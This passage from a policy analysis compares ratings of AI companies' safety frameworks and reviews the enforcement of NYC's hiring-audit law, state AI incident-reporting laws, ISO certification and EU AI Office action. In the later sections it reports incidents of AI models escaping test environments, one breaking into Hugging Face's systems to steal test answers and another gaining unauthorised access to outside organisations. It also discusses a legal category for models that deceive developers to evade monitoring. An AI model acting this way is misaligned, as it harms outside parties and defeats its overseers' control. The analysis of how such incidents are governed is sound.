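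They then combined this mark with the others, giving more weight to the criteria they considered more important. Google DeepMind scored 22%, 21%, 27% and 12% in the four areas, an average of 20.5%. Its published total is 20%, and the difference presumably comes from rounding.

Another rater might have given the clause 25%, since it doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. If all 65 criteria counted equally, that change would lower the total by 25 / 65, or about 0.4 percentage points. Anthropic and OpenAI are about one point apart, so three such disagreements could reverse their order. The gap between Anthropic and Cohere is far too large for such disagreements to explain.

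The study doesn't report how often its raters disagreed. One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until "disagreements were minimal". Reviewers who have seen a colleague's score may be inclined to accept it, so this process gives weaker evidence of agreement than separate scoring would. However, readers can check the scores, because the team published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780.

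Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company can earn credit for a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. A high score therefore suggests that a policy is specific, but the policy could still have loopholes.

### Letter grades from a panel

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies from A to F. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, most of which concern companies' conduct, research or products. Only one area covers the safety policies themselves. The table compares the grades in that area with SaferAI's scores for the five companies in both studies.

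| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, safety policies only |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The other four companies had no published policy. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D−, partly because they have dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral got F. Across the index, companies did worst on preparation for existential risks, where none got above D+.

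The similar rankings are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The two studies also graded different versions of some policies. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the 2026 rewrite, while the panel graded the rewritten version. Anthropic still came first, although one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also credited the policy's detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review, so a single grade may not show that a promise has become weaker.

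Each reviewer graded only the areas that suited their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. An A and an F average to the same grade as two Cs, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed.

Companies could provide evidence before the panel graded them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and the other four did not. The answers add facts about the companies' practices but are not the companies' replies to their grades.

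Companies are often criticized for reserving the right to relax their safeguards if competitors are less careful. Stelling and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. That may justify including such a clause, but it doesn't help an outsider decide whether a company has used it properly.

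### What the raters reward

SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the criteria favour numbers. Its example of a risk tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post presenting an earlier version of the ratings, advises readers short of time to read only the section on quantitative risk tolerance. OpenAI's policy treats harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy still scored only 10% on quantifying risk tolerance, because it doesn't specify what probability of such harm is acceptable.

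A lawyer might see less value in that probability. Suppose a company puts its yearly chance of causing a disaster at 0.5% and a critic puts it at 5%. Even if the critic is right, there will be no disaster in 95% of years, so a year without one is weak evidence for either estimate. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether the company has met the tolerance, even though it contains a number.

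The lawyer might prefer a duty that courts are used to applying, such as reasonable care, with a right for injured people to sue. That duty would score low on SaferAI's criteria for numerical thresholds. Both professions would probably consider discretion clauses weak, since wording like "may consider" gives a court little to enforce.

The institute's panel has a similar slant. Five of the seven reviewers are AI researchers, one specialises in international governance, and one leads an advocacy group. None of their published biographies mentions legal training. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". It recommends measurable or quantitative thresholds to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but it also wants OpenAI's thresholds to be "externally enforceable", which lawyers would presumably want too. Asking a few lawyers to grade the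 same evidence would show how much the reviewers' training matters.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed broader criteria. The rubric has seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators, and six grades from A to F. The criteria include how hard a policy's commitments are to meet and whether the staff who carry them out have enough power, as well as whether the policy would keep risks acceptable. A company that promised more tests than it could complete might do well with SaferAI but badly on this rubric. Anderljung later helped draft the governance part of the EU code.

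The paper contains only sample grades for unnamed policies, so it doesn't rank any companies. Alaga and colleagues warn that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that raters may be inconsistent. They suggest, among other things, a Delphi study, in which experts grade a policy separately, discuss their reasons, then grade it again. If the organisers published the first round of grades by profession, readers could see whether engineers and lawyers disagreed before the discussion influenced them.

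### Hints about the drafters

SaferAI's study discloses in a footnote that SaferAI helped write one of the policies it scored, that of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. This is the closest thing to a link between drafters and scores. G42's policy came third with 24%. It did best on governance, where its 38% was second to Anthropic's 49%. It scored 90% both for having a risk committee and for committing to annual external audits. Without governance, its average would fall to about 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at about 23%.

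G42 may have scored well because risk-management specialists write good procedures. But SaferAI, which advised G42, also wrote the criteria, so its advice may have helped because it knew what would be scored. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with less advanced models sometimes score well because they face less pressure to act on what they promise.

Differences within the policies are more informative. The best score for protecting models from theft was 74%, while the best for safeguards against misuse was 40%. Stelling and colleagues think theft protection may score higher because companies can borrow established practices from cybersecurity. That supports the view that immature methods, more than the drafters' training, keep some clauses vague. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company's security engineers may have written the section on theft and other staff the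 section on misuse.

The institute also compares two Anthropic documents. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet its legal duties, defines large-scale harm as including more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. These figures closely match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's AI safety law. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the term only for more extreme dangers, such as threats to humanity's existence, and gives no such figures. The numbers therefore probably came from legislation, not from what Anthropic's engineers preferred. The compliance document still describes dangerous capabilities in words, so the law made only part of it more precise.

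### A blind comparison

A study to detect the effect of the drafters' profession would have to record who wrote each text and keep that information from the people who score it. IEEE's AI standards would be a reasonable place to start, because they are voluntary and list the members of their working groups.

1. One team removes the titles and names, splits the standards into single requirements, and shuffles them.
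2. Engineers and lawyers separately code every requirement. They record whether it contains a number or a test with a defined result, whether it leaves the verdict to the regulated party, and whether it names somebody else who checks compliance.
3. A second team records each drafter's training, occupation and employer, with rules for mixed careers that it fixes in advance.
4. The researchers then combine the two sets of records and compare standards on similar subjects with the same legal effect.

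Using coders from both professions would show whether lawyers and engineers interpret the same clause differently. The researchers should report how much the coders agree beyond chance. If two coders agree on 80 of 100 requirements and would agree on 50 by chance, the agreement score is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The study would need many working groups, because requirements from the same group are likely to resemble one another. Suppose groups of mostly engineers put numbers in 30% of their requirements and groups of mostly lawyers in 20%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points among groups of each kind. The researchers would need about 36 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the difference were 20 points, about ten of each would be enough. Even ten groups of mostly lawyers could be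 hard to find, so the researchers might have to compare groups by their share of lawyers instead of sorting them into two kinds.

Coders might also recognise a lawyer's style. The researchers could ask the coders to guess the drafters' profession, and treat the results with caution if the guesses were much better than chance. The researchers should also have any surviving first drafts coded, because a committee may have deleted a number that one of its engineers proposed.

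## What happened when the texts were enforced or audited

Raters can identify a vague clause, but they can't tell whether anyone will exploit it until the text is in use. Legislators and lawyers wrote most of the AI rules that have an enforcement record. New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied to hiring software since July 2023, has one of the longest such records.

### A number borrowed from employment law

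Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must tell them about the tool, commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor has to calculate impact ratios, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains as the rate at which the tool selects people from one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often.

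Suppose 400 people apply for jobs and the software shortlists these numbers.

| Applicants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 30 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| Black | 27 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

The software selects 28.5% of men and 24.5% of women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.86. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.86. Both are above 0.8, so they pass the four-fifths rule. But the software selects 22% of Black women, compared with 30% of white men, which gives a ratio of 0.73. The law requires auditors to report on these combined groups too, so an employer can't hide the gap by reporting only the averages for sex and race.

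Few AI laws contain a measure this exact, and this one came from employment law. Legislators and lawyers will evidently use a number when their field already has one.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.73 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore use different evidence and report different ratios for the same tool.

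The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. But reliability depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the total. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 199, which is large enough to reveal a serious gap.

### Which tools count

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, tried to make this phrase more precise. Under its rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

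Suppose two employers rent the same software. The first bases 40% of its decision on the software's score and 30% each on an interview and a written test. The second bases 50% on the score and 50% on the interview. The first employer needs an audit because the score has the largest weight. The second apparently doesn't, because the score and the interview have equal weight, even though the score influences its decisions more than it does the first employer's.

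Two assessors who knew the weights would probably agree about both employers, so this definition is fairly measurable. But outsiders don't know the weights, and an employer can change them to avoid an audit. By trying to be precise, the agency may have made this loophole easier to use, since a court could have decided that a score with half the weight "substantially" assists a decision. The law students who replaced "undue hardship" with an income threshold made a similar tradeoff.

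*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) studied what employers did in the first months. For the study, 155 students searched employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 that had published an audit, 13 that had published a notice about their tools, and 11 that had published both.

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their tools didn't count. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether one was required. Their sample also consisted mostly of firms that hire graduates of one university, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

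Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which is surprisingly few. The tools may be fair, but auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a poor ratio could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. This incentive comes from how the law interacts with discrimination law, so hiring more inspectors would only partly solve the problem.

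The law did change some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City.

### What the city's inspectors missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

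All 32 companies had already published audits, so the definition of a covered tool can't explain these failures. The comptroller's staff could also identify problems from the same text, including doubts about whether some auditors were independent. The city had a workbook for such checks and a technology office that could advise on them, but its inspectors had used neither.

The agency blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential problems the comptroller found. Limited resources may explain the first refusal, but they are a weaker excuse for the second, since the comptroller's staff had already done much of the work.

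Better inspectors would still have trouble with employers that publish nothing. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt say it allows proactive enforcement. They may be describing different powers, because an inspector can read any company's website but may not be able to demand its hiring records. Without those records, nobody can check how much weight an employer gives a score.

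The law remains in force, and the city has promised better training, complaint handling and reviews. In August 2026, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still cited the comptroller's findings as one of three notable developments in the regulation of AI at work.

### Three states with one definition

California's legislature passed a broad AI safety bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too burdensome for developers. Newsom then convened a group of experts, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar. Their June 2025 report shaped SB 53, a second attempt by Senator Scott Wiener, a lawyer. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to be more open but creates no new liability for harm their models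 cause.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" in exactly the same words as California's SB 53, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California enacted its law first, so the other states presumably borrowed the wording. One of the RAISE Act's main sponsors, Alex Bores, has a master's degree in computer science, and the other, Andrew Gounardes, is a lawyer. Bores's technical training made no visible difference to this definition.

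The laws treat a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report four kinds of incident:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm on a catastrophic scale
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

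The numerical thresholds are clear but very high for a duty that only requires a report. If a model carried out a cyberattack that cost $900 million, hurt nobody and involved no deception, its developer apparently wouldn't have to report it.

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 showed how narrow the definition is. OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers. Nobody was injured, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", because OpenAI was measuring hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. They are less sure that the models deceived OpenAI, since the models may just have used every available way to solve the task. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet.

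A report is required only if all three conditions are met. If a lawyer put the chance of meeting the deception condition at 60%, the test condition at 80% and the increased-risk condition at 30%, the chance of meeting all three would be about 14%, assuming they were independent. OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway. If it hadn't, even a well-staffed regulator might have had no right to a report, so the weakness here is in the wording of the laws. When a report is due, the laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

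### Answering for your own policy

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Companies could once break such promises without penalty, but each violation can now cost them up to $1 million. The penalties also cover false and misleading statements, and only the attorney general can seek penalties, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Companies have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

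The New York and Illinois laws both take effect in January 2027. The New York law gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Such a duty may require little of a company whose policy is vague. Suppose one company promises to test each new model for biological risks within 30 days, while another promises to test "at appropriate intervals". If both take 45 days, the first has broken its policy and could be fined, but the second can say that it considered 45 days appropriate. These laws therefore give companies a reason to remove precise promises, whoever drafts their policies. Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing a round of tests could have been a violation if the deadline had been in a framework covered by SB 53.

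Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate documents for their legal duties, which may let them make more ambitious promises elsewhere without the same legal risk. But a vague framework doesn't protect a company that lies about what it did. Publishing a framework also lets critics such as SaferAI compare its wording with that of other companies' frameworks.

Only California's law was in force in 2026, and it is unclear whether the attorney general has used it against anyone. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous summaries of the incidents that companies report. These could show how often companies report incidents, but not how many incidents they decided they didn't have to report.

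Illinois goes further and requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could find a missed test that outsiders would never hear about. But if a company's framework calls for tests "as appropriate", the auditor can do little more than confirm that someone decided what was appropriate. In New York City, the comptroller's staff found potential problems even in audits that employers had chosen to publish, which suggests that someone should also check the auditors' work.

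### What an ISO certificate shows

AI companies can already pay a certification body to audit them against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. The audit checks whether the company's procedures meet the standard. The certification body, rather than ISO, issues the certificate.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. In 2026 one of its models reached the internet during a test and gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The incident suggests that customers shouldn't treat a certificate as evidence that a company can contain its models. It doesn't prove that the certification body made a mistake, because the certificate may not have covered the test. Even if it did, a company can meet the standard by recording such a failure and correcting its procedures.

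Certification may still help, for instance if keeping records leads a company to notice problems sooner. To find out, researchers would need to compare incidents at certified companies with those at similar uncertified companies. They would also have to account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek certification. The certificates don't give error rates, and companies rarely publish the full audit reports, so outsiders don't have the data for a good comparison.

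### The EU's first cases

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate their models without waiting for a complaint or an incident report. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

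The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's (2026) *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

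By October the office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the office considered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests sent to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The safety chapter of the code of practice, which both companies have signed, covers the same subjects.

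The European Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that it was preparing to do so that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, which the code's thirteen drafters did not write. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. If the exemption applies, the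 code's reporting deadlines won't help the Commission, however precise they are.

As with New York City's hiring law and the state laws, the dispute is about what the text covers, and nobody needs to dispute a measurement. Legislators and officials wrote the limits on scope in all three cases, but that is weak evidence about lawyers' drafting, because any binding text needs such limits and a company that can show it falls outside them doesn't have to contest anything else.

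The EU also has few inspectors. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office can call on a panel of 60 independent scientific experts, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists four of the code's drafters as members: Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. These four can explain what a clause was meant to achieve, but may be slower than outsiders to see that it has failed.

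National governments are further behind. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for supervising AI products. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, including the hiring tools that JTC 21's standards cover. They have until December 2027 to find inspectors who can check a company's bias tests more thoroughly than New York City did.
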